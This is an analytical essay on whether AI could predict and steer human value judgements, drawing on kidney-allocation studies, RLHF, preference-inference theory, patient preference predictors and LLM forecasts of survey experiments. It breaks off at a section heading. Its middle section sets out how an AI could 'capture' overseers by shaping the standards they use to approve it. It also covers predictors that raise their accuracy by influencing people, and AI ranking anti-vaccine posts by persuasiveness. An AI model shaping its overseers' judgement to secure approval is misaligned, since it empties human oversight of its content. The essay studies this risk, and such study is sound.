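# Whether advanced AI could predict and shape human value judgements, and what that would mean for oversight

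## The question and the argument behind it

People control AI systems largely by judging what the systems do against ideas of good and bad, then approving or rejecting it. Those ideas change over time, sometimes because people reason their way to new ones. It is an open question whether a very capable AI could predict such changes, whether it could also cause them, and what human approval would be worth if it could.

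Suppose a hospital committee decides who gets donor organs. An AI system drafts a ranking of patients, and the committee votes to accept or change it. At first the members care only about how many years of life each patient would gain from a transplant. Later they decide that time on the waiting list should count too.

Suppose a committee has one organ to allocate. Patient A would gain 14 years of life and has waited 1 year. Patient B would gain 11 years and has waited 6. An AI might try to predict a single vote, such as whether the committee will choose A tonight. Or it might try to predict the evaluative standard behind the vote, meaning whatever a person or group uses to judge options as better or worse. At first, the committee's standard is "most life years gained".

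Now suppose a test shows that A's body will probably reject the organ. A's expected gain drops from 14 years to 9, and the committee switches to B. An AI might predict this too, but it would be predicting a new verdict caused by new facts, since nobody has changed their mind about what matters. When the members decide that waiting should count, they revise the standard itself, while the facts about A and B stay the same. That kind of revision would be the most interesting to predict.

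An observer could easily confuse the last two, as a simple calculation shows. A common model of choices between two options scores each option as a weighted sum of its features. The natural logarithm of the odds of choosing A equals A's score minus B's. The weights represent the standard, and the features represent the facts. In this example, each year of life gained has a weight of 1, and each year of waiting has a weight of 0 before the revision and 1 after it.

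| Situation | Score of A | Score of B | Chance that the committee picks A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original facts, original standard | 14 | 11 | 95% |
| New fact about A, original standard | 9 | 11 | 12% |
| Original facts, revised standard | 15 | 17 | 12% |

The new test result and the new standard lead to the same prediction about this vote. To tell them apart, an observer needs another case, such as two patients who would gain equally but have waited for different lengths of time. The original standard gives no reason to prefer either patient, while the revised standard favours the one who has waited longer.

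Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) observed something close to this in *Moral Change or Noise?*, which asked lay people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Eight features described each patient, including life years gained and years on the waiting list. The 404 people in the analysis did at least three sessions of 60 comparisons over up to two weeks, and six of the comparisons came back twice in every session. On average, people changed their answer to the same case 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the case. The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session to estimate how much weight the person gave each feature. The models from two sessions tended to agree less when the sessions were further apart, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024)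 had already found such differences between sessions in a study with far fewer participants.

Participants' answers and the standards behind them did not always change together. Compared with the median participant, 55 people gave less stable answers but had a more stable fitted model, and 49 showed the reverse. The repeated cases never changed, so new facts about the patients cannot explain why people switched answers. Tiredness or a real change of mind might. Some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, which could mean they were getting tired or working out what they cared about. Keswani and colleagues conclude that a record of choices is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

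Interviews reveal a bit more, because people give their reasons. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), also about kidneys, two participants changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents matter when the interviewers asked them why, which looks like a revision of their standards. Others said they needed more information and that it might change their verdict, which looks like applying the same standard to new facts. One participant, who is harder to classify, came to treat the hours a patient could work after the transplant as a proxy for quality of life. This added a new factor to the decision, but the participant may have cared about quality of life all along.

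Whole communities also revise their standards. The essay *AI working within norms, AI working on norms* distinguishes work done within a set of norms from work on the norms themselves, and gives the literary canon as one example. Feminist critics argued about what literature is for and whose experience counts as universal, and syllabuses eventually changed. The essay treats this as more than a shift in taste because people gave reasons and some of those reasons persuaded others. The organ committee's change would be of the same kind if its members reached it through argument.

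### Why building AI already involves predicting human judgement

Developers have a practical reason to predict what people will approve of, because they use such predictions to train AI systems. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025) describes the basic recipe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers start with a language model that can follow instructions. They show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which answer each person prefers. They use those records to train a second model, the reward model, to score any answer. The formula from the organ example converts the gap between two scores into the probability that a person would prefer one answer to the other. Training adjusts the reward model until the answers people chose tend to score higher. The language model then writes many new answers, the reward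 model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

In that last step, the language model learns to give answers that people are predicted to approve of, and no person needs to look at them.

The prediction can also go out of date. If the hospital trained a reward model on the committee's early votes and the members later changed their minds, the model would still favour patient A until somebody collected new votes and retrained it. Lambert notes more generally that reinforcement learning was developed around fixed rewards, while human preferences change over time.

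RLHF is now one part of a larger process. Developers also use written principles, checklists for particular prompts, and tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the answer. Training on tasks a program can check doesn't depend on predicting anyone's opinion. Training on ratings from other AI models often does, at least when the AI rater is meant to agree with people. Lambert puts the cost of a human preference judgement at roughly a dollar or more and that of an AI one at under a cent. Only the companies that train the latest models know how they balance human and AI ratings.

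### Oversight, shaping and capture

Oversight means people's ability to judge an AI system's conduct and to correct, stop or redirect it. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) defines it in nearly the same way, as the capacity to monitor, interpret and intervene when required, and argues that it is more than a set of checkpoints. A hospital could have a committee, a vote and signed minutes and still lack oversight of an AI system it uses.

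Shaping means causing a change in someone's standards, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, the AI's reports might print each patient's waiting time in large type at the top of the page because a designer thought it looked tidy. After a year of reading them, the members might start to feel that waiting time matters. If the layout caused that change, it shaped their standards. Their new standard isn't necessarily wrong, since waiting time may always have deserved some weight without anyone noticing.

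*The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) describes a broader version of this. Language models carry values from their training and from companies' design decisions, and users who treat the output as neutral information may take on those values without knowing it. The paper also grants that AI advice can show people alternatives they would never have considered, which is a welcome form of shaping.

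Capture is a narrower state, in which overseers' standards depend so much on the AI they oversee that their approval no longer checks it. An AI can shape one of their standards without capturing them. A committee that cares about waiting time can still reject a ranking that ignores it, even if the AI's reports first led the members to care. The committee would be captured if its idea of a good ranking changed to fit whatever ranking the AI favoured.

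Capture is different from rubber-stamping. A human in the loop may just quickly endorse the machine's option, so *The social consequences of AI delegation* asks whether that person has the time, information, incentives and engagement to contest it. A captured committee could have all of these. It could debate for three hours and go through every patient's file, and it would still approve the ranking. More time would not help much, because the standard the committee applied came from the system under review.

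### The argument in five steps

One reason people give for keeping humans in charge is that human values change. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), mostly at Google DeepMind, make this argument at the end of *Human-AI Complementarity*, a study of fact-checking AI-written text. Their AI rater judged 87.7 percent of sentences correctly, compared with 80.6 percent for a majority vote of unassisted human raters and 91.3 percent for the best combination of the two. The researchers expect AI raters to improve, and they ask whether humans will still be necessary. They answer partly that values keep evolving, and that an AI is unlikely to work out what people want in completely new situations without consulting them. When some of the researchers presented the work on the forum LessWrong under the same title, the commenter Charlie Steiner objected that a reviewing committee is itself a physical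 system, which a good enough AI could predict.

If Steiner is right about that, a more worrying line of thought opens up:

1. AI can predict human choices well.
2. This ability extends to people's values and to the revision of their standards.
3. A system that can predict revisions can steer them.
4. Oversight works only if the overseers' standards are sufficiently independent of the system they oversee.
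5. So such a system could empty oversight of its content while leaving its forms in place.

The conclusion is only about what such a system would be able to do, not whether anyone would build one or whether it would use the ability.

Evidence about choices is the easiest to collect. Researchers can hide some of the committee's votes, have an AI predict them, and count how often it is right. Its accuracy is hard to interpret without a benchmark, and people's own consistency is a natural one. In the kidney study, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated case 6 to 20 percent of the time on average. A predictor that sees only the case can do no better than name the usual answer, so it would be right at most roughly 80 to 94 percent of the time on those cases.

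Predictions of values and revisions need a different test. An AI could predict every vote for a year and then fail completely in the month the committee starts taking waiting time into account. In a fair trial, the AI would forecast which new consideration the members were going to adopt before they adopted it, and its forecast would be scored against a baseline forecast of no change. The trial would also have to distinguish revisions from responses to new facts and from noise, which the kidney studies show is hard to do with votes alone. Keswani and colleagues trained models on one session and scored them on later ones. For the least stable participants, errors grew significantly with distance from the training session in three of four tests. But those models were built on the assumption that each participant's standard was fixed. The results are evidence about how a predictor performs when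 people's standards change, but they provide little evidence about whether a better predictor could forecast the change.

An AI that could predict the committee's judgements would not necessarily be able to steer them, just as astronomers can predict eclipses but cannot move the moon. To steer the committee, the AI would have to predict what the members would come to think after seeing each of several possible reports, and it would need some control over which report they saw. Researchers could study this by randomly assigning people to AI advisers that lean in different directions, waiting, and then comparing the standards people use on cases the adviser never discussed. Formal models of predictions that change the outcomes they predict are also relevant.

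Most of the difficulty with the independence premise lies in the word "sufficiently". The committee members learned their standards from medical school, colleagues and patients they remember, so someone who holds this premise needs to explain how much dependence on the AI is too much, and what else effective oversight requires. This is partly a philosophical question, but some of it can be tested by planting bad rankings among the AI's proposals and checking whether committees that have worked with the system for years catch fewer of them than newcomers do.

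Such a test needs a measure of quality that is independent of the committee's own approval. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that the same is true of preference-based training in general, where approval can serve oversight only if someone audits it against independent measures of how good the oversight is. Otherwise, training on raters whose judgement has degraded could produce systems that reward the conditions that make oversight ineffective. In the hospital, this would create a loop in which the members' votes train the reward model, the reward model trains the AI, and the AI writes the reports that the members read before they vote again.

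If the conclusion came true, the sign would be a committee that still meets, argues and votes as before but approves bad rankings about as often as good ones. This sign would be hard to apply, because someone has to decide which rankings are bad. If the members have revised their standard, they may accept a ranking that the old standard would reject, and they may be right to do so.

The argument also overlooks that standards can be shaped without forecasting, as when the tidy page layout changed the committee's standard although nobody predicted anything. If AI were very bad at predicting revisions, the argument would fail as written, but the overseers' standards could still come to depend on the system they oversee.

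## Why predicting a choice is not the same as predicting a value

In the organ example, an observer could not tell from one vote whether the committee had learned a new fact or revised its standard, but could tell from a well-chosen second case. Some questions about values stay open however many cases the observer collects, because a choice depends on a person's values, their beliefs and the mistakes they make in acting on both. An observer who sees only the choices can explain them with different combinations of the three.

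Suppose a member votes for patient A, who would gain more years of life, over patient B, who has waited longer. She may care about life years. She may instead care about waiting time and believe that A has waited longer because somebody swapped the files. Or she may care about waiting time, know the facts and tick the wrong box. Seeing how she votes in more cases would probably show which explanation is right, because errors like these rarely repeat, but systematic mistakes are much harder to detect.

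### Two members who vote alike

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, worked out how severe the problem can be. They model a person as having two parts, a reward function and a planner. The reward function scores outcomes and represents what the person values. The planner turns those values into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. In symbols, p(R) = π, where p is the planner, R is the reward function and π is what the person does in every situation.

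They then assume the observer already knows π, so it can predict every action perfectly and has nothing left to learn from watching. Even so, the observer can't rule out any reward function, because for any R, some planner would produce π from it.

One of these alternative explanations reverses both the goal in the obvious explanation and the way the person acts on it. Suppose Ines, a committee member, wants transplants to add as many years of life as possible, and votes for whichever patient would gain more. Viktor, another member, wants transplants to add as few years as possible, but he reasons so badly that he consistently votes against his own goal, so he chooses the same patient as Ines.

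| Life years gained | Ines's scores (she picks the higher) | Viktor's scores (he picks the lower) | Both vote for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gains 14, B gains 11 | A 14, B 11 | A −14, B −11 | A |
| A gains 9, B gains 11 | A 9, B 11 | A −9, B −11 | B |

A planner p with reward function R and the reversed planner −p with the reversed reward function −R produce the same choice between any two patients. The two reversals cancel out, so (−p)(−R) = p(R).

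The same thing happens if the members are a little erratic. In the organ example, the log odds of choosing A were the weight on life years times the difference in life years. Here we also multiply by a number for how a member responds to scores, which is positive for someone who tends to pick the higher score and negative for someone who tends to pick the lower. Ines has a weight of 1 and a response of 1, while Viktor has −1 for both. The forecast depends only on the product of weight and response, which is 1 for each of them, so each picks A over B 95 percent of the time.

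Interviewing Viktor wouldn't reveal his values either, because his answers are part of his behaviour. If he wants patients to die but his planner gets everything backwards, he will say he wants them to live.

The votes fit both accounts equally well, so they can't be the reason nobody would seriously suspect a colleague of being Viktor. An AI can forecast votes without knowing which account is true, but it needs to know in order to get the members what they want, because Ines wants transplants that add more years and Viktor wants ones that add fewer. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that if an AI can't rule out any reward function, then whatever it does, it falls short under some reward function by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

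### Why the simplest explanation doesn't settle it

Preferring the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists tend to do, gives little reason to reject the story about Viktor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates both the planner and the reward function. Viktor's program is Ines's program with two minus signs added, so it is barely longer.

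Some silly explanations of Ines's behaviour are also very short. One is that she values nothing and simply behaves as she does. Another is that she values exactly the action she takes in each situation, so she never makes a mistake. A short program can build either explanation from a record of her behaviour. Any correct explanation must contain enough information to reproduce that behaviour, so these two are close to the shortest possible.

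A believable account of Ines needs more detail. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann discuss, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a real person would be long, because it would have to include how much each such bias affects her and in which situations.

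The results about the minus signs and the silly explanations are proved for programming languages that can express simple operations briefly. Without that condition, someone could design a language in which the right answer came out shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that believable accounts are longer, based on examples and on the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality.

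Ruling Viktor out requires an assumption about people that no amount of observation could supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption and compare it to Hume's point that nobody can get from what is to what ought to be without an extra premise. A popular choice is to assume that people mostly pick the option they score higher, with random mistakes. The organ example relied on this assumption, which makes the response number positive and so rules Viktor out.

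That assumption fails when mistakes are systematic. If a member consistently favours the patient listed first, a model that allows only for random mistakes will treat being listed first as something she values. Researchers can write particular biases, such as short-sightedness, into the planner. They could also start from people's judgements about when others are being irrational, which often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this agreement that people already share normative assumptions, though nobody has written them all down.

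Such assumptions are more contentious in ordinary cases. Imagine again that the AI's reports print waiting times in large type and that the committee starts to favour patients who have waited longer. An observer could attribute the change to the reward function, meaning that the members now value waiting time, or to the planner, meaning that they still value only life years but the large type distracts them. Both accounts give the same forecasts as long as the layout stays the same. Shrinking the type would be a useful experiment, but if the votes then changed back, someone would still have to decide whether the large type had distorted the members' judgement or the small type was hiding something they cared about.

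### Judging facts and judging norms

Developers could make a more ordinary mistake by collecting answers to the wrong question. They might ask people to record plain facts about each case and let a computer apply the rule, because facts seem less open to dispute than verdicts. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this method gives the verdicts people would reach themselves.

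The researchers invented a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for apartment buildings and a comment policy for an online forum. Each rule prohibited three features. For dogs, these were being large, badly groomed or aggressive, according to a University of Toronto summary. One group of online workers said whether each feature was present in an item, without seeing any rule. The researchers counted the item as a violation if a worker had ticked at least one feature. Another group read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer. Each of the four settings had 2,000 items, and 20 people from each group labelled each item.

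In all four settings, the factual answers produced more violations, although the two procedures should logically give the same result. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. The two groups differed significantly on 3.5 percent of the comments and 37.8 percent of the meals, including 63 percent of the meals whose features people disagreed about.

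Balagopalan and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap. Telling the first group what the features were for, such as deciding whether clothes suited an office, did not close it. In smaller checks, it made no significant difference whether people judged compliance instead of violation, or whether they gave their verdict before or after their reasons.

The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when their answer amounts to an accusation. Suppose, for example, that a worker is 60 percent sure that a dog counts as large. If both kinds of error are equally bad, she should answer yes whenever she is more than 50 percent sure. If wrongly accusing the owner is twice as bad as wrongly letting the dog in, she should answer yes only when she is more than 67 percent sure. She would then tick "large" in the factual task but find no violation in the other task, even though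 her belief about the dog is the same in both.

The data don't prove this, since people who had read the rule were also less likely to mark the features themselves, for 11 of the 12 features. They may have set a higher bar or looked at the dogs differently, and the difficulty of telling which is a small-scale example of the identification problem.

The gap carried over to AI models, where those trained on the factual labels predicted people's verdicts less accurately than those trained on the verdict labels and found too many violations. The loss of accuracy was about as large as that from adding random errors to 20 to 40 percent of the labels, or from discarding 50 to 95 percent of the data. For comments, switching a small model from the factual labels to the verdict labels improved accuracy by 5.5 percent, while using a larger model with the factual labels improved it by 2.1 percent. All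 of these models are tiny by current standards, but a stronger model trained on the same factual labels would mostly learn to reproduce them more faithfully.

Asking people directly for their verdict at least remedies this mistake. It takes more work than inferring the verdict from their choices, but it doesn't require a theory of human irrationality.

### Forecasting what an unconscious patient would choose

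Some hospital patients cannot say what treatment they want. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) describe S, a 26-year-old woman who suffered severe brain damage during a cardiac arrest. Six months later, she is in a persistent vegetative state, kept alive by a feeding tube. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want to be kept alive this way.

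In many countries, whoever decides for a patient who cannot decide for herself should try to choose as she would have chosen. This standard is called substituted judgement. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* splits it into a question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others should follow that decision. A predictor could only help answer the question about what she would have decided.

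Relatives often wrongly predict what a patient would want, so the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor in 2014. It would use a survey of many people about imaginary medical situations to find links between their answers and traits such as age and religion. Earp and colleagues want to personalise this by further training a language model on the patient's emails, posts, health records and answers to questionnaires. A survey might show that most young women like S would refuse the feeding tube, while her own writing might suggest that she would want it.

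Personalisation is partly a response to the charge that statistics about other people are the wrong kind of basis for a decision about an individual. The problem is familiar in law. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 people at a concert climbed the fence instead of paying. Anyone picked at random probably climbed it, but most people would not want a court to fine that person on that figure alone. In *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence* (2018), the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argued that anyone troubled by this in court should also worry when doctors use such statistics to judge what a patient would want. The argument does not apply to readers who would accept the fine.

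Some critics object that a machine cannot appreciate the patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that nobody demands this of relatives. If a brother correctly reports what the patient told him last month, doctors will listen even if he has no idea why she felt that way. This is a fair answer to the objection, but a language model that generates a new answer in her style is not reporting something she said, as the brother is.

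Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, uses this difference to pose a dilemma. If S's messages contain real evidence about her wishes, her family would do better to read them, with dates and context, than to rely on a model that has blended jokes with serious remarks. If they contain no such evidence, the model will draw on patterns from the general population and still sound like her. Even if it guessed right, perhaps because people who order Chinese food and watch horror films tend to refuse life support, the guess would not be based on her values. Marchegiani therefore proposes a search tool that shows the family her actual words.

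The dilemma seems too simple, because evidence can be spread across thousands of messages. Together they might reveal how S felt about dependence, risk and her faith, even if no single message would be worth showing to a doctor. A model might detect that pattern where a search would miss it, but her family would have no easy way to tell it from a guess about horror films.

Even an accurate forecast that rests only on evidence about S would probably not carry her authority. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, draw on an argument by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock that writing an advance directive, which gives a patient's instructions for later care, is an act of deciding as well as evidence of what the patient would choose. A bank might predict with certainty that a customer will take out a loan, but she owes nothing until she signs.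 For the same reason, a perfect forecast of how the organ committee will vote does not count as the committee's vote.

That objection is strongest when a forecast replaces a decision the patient could have made. S can't decide now, so her family will have to rely on some sort of guess with or without a predictor. Funer and Hempeler accept that a predictor may help in such cases, though they would rather put effort into helping people write directives. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, points out that if autonomy means making one's own decisions, prediction looks futile, but so do guesses by relatives. If autonomy means that treatment fits the patient's preferences, an accurate forecast could serve it well.

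In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp and colleagues, who defend personalised predictors, concede to a critic that the goal is to find the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, even where she would have chosen something else. In their example, a patient would have refused a drip because of a morbid fear of needles, and they say this fear should not decide her treatment.

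This seems right, but it means predicting values instead of choices, and the available tests still measure choices. The usual test, which Earp and colleagues also recommend, is to ask healthy people what they would want in imaginary situations and compare their answers with the predictions. If a participant refuses a drip because of a needle phobia, a predictor that forecasts the refusal is marked right, and one that discounts the phobia is marked wrong. To score the predictors fairly, researchers would first have to separate answers that express values from answers that express fear. That requires a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described, and people will disagree about it. For example, a surgeon may think a patient is mistaken to refuse a blood transfusion on religious grounds, while the patient sees the refusal as an expression of their values.

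Sharadin's *Predicting and Preferring* raises a different worry, that a predictor can become more accurate either by adjusting its forecasts to fit patients or by causing patients to fit its forecasts. Training that rewards only accuracy favours neither route. Sharadin imagines a doctor who shows a patient gruesome pictures of surgery because the hospital's model predicted that the patient prefers radiation. This is obviously wrong, but Sharadin argues that nobody can yet guarantee that a trained model has no incentive to produce a similar effect. He makes the same objection to personalised predictors in *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*.

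Training a model only on old records doesn't reward it for influencing anyone. The worry about influence applies to people who see their forecasts while they can still respond, which excludes unconscious patients. Healthy people could easily see theirs, since some commentators have proposed using a predictor to fill in a draft directive for a healthy person to approve. If she signs a draft she would never have written, the signature makes it her decision, but it may reveal less about what she valued before she read it.

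### Right outcomes and the wrong reasons

A brother who speaks for S only has to report her wishes, while a judge or an organ committee has to justify a decision to the people it affects. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that an AI could not provide this justification even if it predicted every ruling correctly.

The argument starts with a Martian who knows the position of every particle and can predict, word for word, what any human judge will write. The Martian takes over the court and orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings. When Tom asks why, the Martian can only answer that particles were arranged so that a human judge would have printed this ruling. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why Tom owes the money. A "syntax monster", which predicts rulings from patterns in earlier texts, could only cite those patterns. Ebrahimi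 Afrouzi thinks any AI that works from statistical correlations has the same problem. It could still replace an economist who forecasts markets, because a market forecast needs no moral justification.

The weak point is the step from the monster to real AI. A Martian could also explain a human judge's ruling in terms of particles, and nobody would conclude that she had no reasons. So the argument needs the further claim that reasons can guide her but not any system built on correlations. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks this follows from how the technology works, but a critic could say that it depends on what the correlations together enable the system to do. The ideal is also stricter than much of legal practice. As Balagopalan and colleagues note, juries don't usually report their factual findings before their verdict, and many officials give reasons only if someone challenges the decision.

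Even so, the argument is right that a forecast leaves out the justification for a choice. An AI might tell patient B's family exactly how the committee would have voted, but if they asked why that was fair, the forecast alone would give them no reasons to examine or dispute.

A hospital that let an AI make value judgements of its own would need to check how good they are. Prewitt (2024), in *Will AI Improve Exponentially At Value Judgments?*, doubts that anyone can measure this. The public can be wrong, and asking wise people instead requires first judging who is wise. A checklist of features that people associate with beauty tests for those features, not for beauty itself. Chess players can trust a chess engine because the rules determine who won, but value judgements have no such rules. Developers can measure how well an AI predicts people's answers, but Prewitt warns that this score would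 also rise if people began to defer to the AI.

Tests can provide evidence of an AI's poor judgement. They can reveal that it changes its ranking when someone changes a patient's name, or that it overlooks a consideration everybody accepts on hearing it. Prewitt therefore goes too far in concluding that we can never learn anything worth taking seriously from such measurements. But a system that passes every such test could still have bad values, and to check for those, the examiners would have to use a standard of their own.

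### If values are only dispositions to choose

So far, the argument has assumed that there is something behind people's choices to get right or wrong, which a philosopher could deny. On a dispositional view, valuing waiting time just means being disposed to choose in certain ways. A member who values it favours the patient who has waited longer when all else is equal, objects to rankings that ignore waiting, and keeps doing so after hearing the arguments against it. If an AI could predict all such choices in all circumstances, it would miss nothing about her values. Ines and Viktor would be one person described in two ways.

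Economists have a related idea, revealed preference, which infers what people want from what they choose by assuming that they choose rationally. Armstrong and Mindermann accept it as an approximation but object that people who fail to reach a goal did not necessarily want to fail. The dispositional view has a good answer to this. A chess player who blunders would take the move back if someone showed her the consequences, and a patient with a needle phobia might accept the drip if a doctor offered a sedative first. These are dispositions too, so a forecast that covered enough circumstances would include them, and we could use it to identify the blunder and the phobia as mistakes from choices alone.

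This also suggests that an AI could avoid the identification problem by predicting what the committee would approve and acting on that prediction, without working out what the committee values. Ines and Viktor would approve the same rankings, so the difference between them would never matter.

But approval varies with the circumstances. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions can change how people assess their own values. The committee might approve different rankings depending on whether waiting times are in large or small type, or whether members have just talked to colleagues or to the AI. A complete forecast would list all of these verdicts, but it wouldn't determine which circumstances should count. The AI or its designers would have to choose those before acting on the forecast. The members could choose instead, but their choice might also depend on how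 they were asked.

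## How well AI predicts choices and changes in attitudes

The complete forecast in that argument, covering every choice in every circumstance, is imaginary. Researchers have measured how well real systems predict votes, survey answers and the effects of persuasive messages, and a few have tried to forecast how public attitudes will change over several years. AI is best at predicting how a large group will respond on average. It is much worse at predicting how particular people will respond, and there is little evidence about how well it predicts change over time.

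### Predicting the results of experiments

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly split people into groups, show each group something different and ask everyone the same question. Suppose half of a sample reads about what it is like to wait years for an organ, and the other half reads something unrelated. Both halves then rate how much waiting time should count, from 1 to 7. If the first half averages 4.8 and the second 4.5, the text had an effect of 0.3 points. To predict that effect, an AI has to forecast how people respond to what they read, as well as what they already think.

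In 2026, *Nature* published a large test of this ability by Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt and colleagues. They collected 70 experiments on nationally representative US samples, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. They gave GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, descriptions of imaginary respondents along with the texts and questions from each experiment, and asked how the respondents would answer. The predicted effect was the difference between the simulated groups' answers.

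These predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. An earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect match) on a slightly different set of effects.

GPT-4's training data might have included reports of some of the experiments, so the study could partly have been testing its memory. To check, the researchers looked separately at experiments that were unpublished and not posted online when the training data ended. The correlation stayed high, so memory probably doesn't explain the result. Well-known models that anyone can download also did well.

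GPT-4 was much worse at predicting the size of the effects. The economist Steve Bickley, who did not co-write the study, notes that its estimates were about twice as large as the real effects. Predictions can be this far off and still correlate highly with the real effects. If three texts shift answers by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 points, and an AI predicts 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the correlation is perfect although every prediction is double the real shift. Such an AI would be useful for choosing the most persuasive text, but it could make a negligible effect look important.

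The correlations were also lower for 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that compare many interventions at once. The AI's predictions for the 606 additional effects in these studies were still comparable to the pooled forecasts of experts. The drop may be partly because the interventions in a megastudy often share the same aim, so they differ little and are hard to rank. Bickley also points out that combining the AI's forecasts with human ones gave better predictions than either alone.

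The researchers also tested a harmful use, which was whether GPT-4 could pick out the social media posts most likely to make people less willing to get a COVID vaccine. As Bickley says, a model that refuses to write such posts might still rank existing ones by how well they would work. Anyone with that ranking can use it to steer people's attitudes simply by sending out the top-ranked post.

It isn't necessarily a route to changing anyone's standards, though, since a frightening post may only change what people believe about the vaccine's risks.

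### Predicting a group and predicting a person

An AI can predict a group's answers well without being able to predict which person will give which answer. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, measured the two abilities separately. They assembled 2.9 million answers from about 400,000 people in 210 experiments, trained language models on 170 experiments and tested them on the other 40. To predict each answer, the model received the person's demographic details, what the person had read and the question.

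The researchers first scored how closely the spread of predicted answers matched the spread of people's real answers. Their best model came 26 percent closer than it had before the extra training, and 13 percent closer than OpenAI's GPT-4o. They also scored how close each prediction was to the person's actual answer, with 100 percent for a perfect prediction. On this measure, the same model's score fell from 72.9 to 69.5 percent after the extra training. Random guessing would score 61.2 percent.

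A model can improve on one measure while getting worse on the other. Suppose a third of a group answers 2 on a scale from 1 to 7, a third answers 4 and a third answers 6, and nobody can tell from their demographic details who will give which answer. A model that always predicts 4 will be off by an average of 1.3 points, but it makes the group look unanimous. A model that guesses 2, 4 and 6 equally often will reproduce the group's disagreement exactly, but it will be off by an average of 1.8 points. A social scientist studying public opinion would usually prefer the second model, while someone trying to predict how one member of the organ committee will vote would prefer the first.

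Kolluri and colleagues also tried a training method that contrasted people who had answered the same question differently. This produced their best score for individuals, but it was only 74.0 percent. Demographic details probably don't contain enough information to do much better.

The models did much better when they had already seen part of an experiment. After training on some of the texts that participants had read, one model matched the spread of answers for the remaining texts 71 percent better than before. For new questions within familiar experiments, the best improvement was 49 percent. The researchers suggest that models may predict well how a message changes people's answers but often misjudge people's initial opinions. If so, an AI that had recorded the organ committee's votes for years would have a considerable advantage over one new to the committee.

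These models are small by current standards. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, used a much stronger one, OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They showed about 2,900 Americans pairs of short life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The stories varied in details such as income and age at death. GPT-5.4 chose between the same pairs. The researchers collected its choices before they published the human data, so it could not have memorised the results.

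Some participants saw the same pair again about four weeks later, which gives a benchmark for how predictable people are. The table converts the study's results into the percentage of choices each predictor would get right.

| What is used to predict a person's choice | Approximate share correct |
|---|---|
| Another person's choice | 61% |
| GPT-5.4, answering immediately | 66% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning first | 68% |
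| The preference of the majority | 71% |
| The same person's choice four weeks earlier | 74% |
| The same person's stable preference, if it were known | 85% |

The majority and stable-preference figures depend on a model of how noisy people's answers are. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that people answer as if at random about 30 percent of the time, and that without this noise about 80 percent of people would prefer the same life in a typical pair. GPT-5.4 identified the majority's preference in an estimated 86 to 92 percent of pairs, though the data are also consistent with 100 percent.

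GPT-5.4 is already close to the limit for a predictor that treats everyone as a typical American. To do much better, it would have to predict where a particular person differs from the majority. The researchers gave it each person's age, gender, marital status and number of children, and then also their answers to eight questions about matters such as risk, work and money, but neither made a meaningful difference.

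The 85 percent limit depends on a noise model that assumes each person's preference stays fixed for the four weeks. If a participant thought about the stories, decided that a long life mattered less than she had believed, and changed her answer, the model would count the change as noise. The kidney studies also had difficulty telling a change of mind from a mistake.

The life stories also show that a model can get better at predicting people's choices while getting worse at identifying the standard behind them. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimated the weights behind people's choices, such as how much income they would trade for a longer life. When GPT-5.4 answered immediately, its choices implied values within 50 percent of the human ones for both longevity and hardship at work. When it reasoned first, it predicted people's choices better, but its implied values for those two attributes were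 between 50 and 150 percent away from the human ones.

The order of the two stories also biased GPT-5.4's immediate answers, about five times as strongly as it biased people's and in the opposite direction.

Some researchers build a "digital twin" of a person, a language model that uses detailed information about that person to answer in their place. In principle, that information could provide what demographic details leave out. However, *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports on a study in which the twins did not yet reproduce the views of the people they were based on.

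### Surveys and elections in 2026

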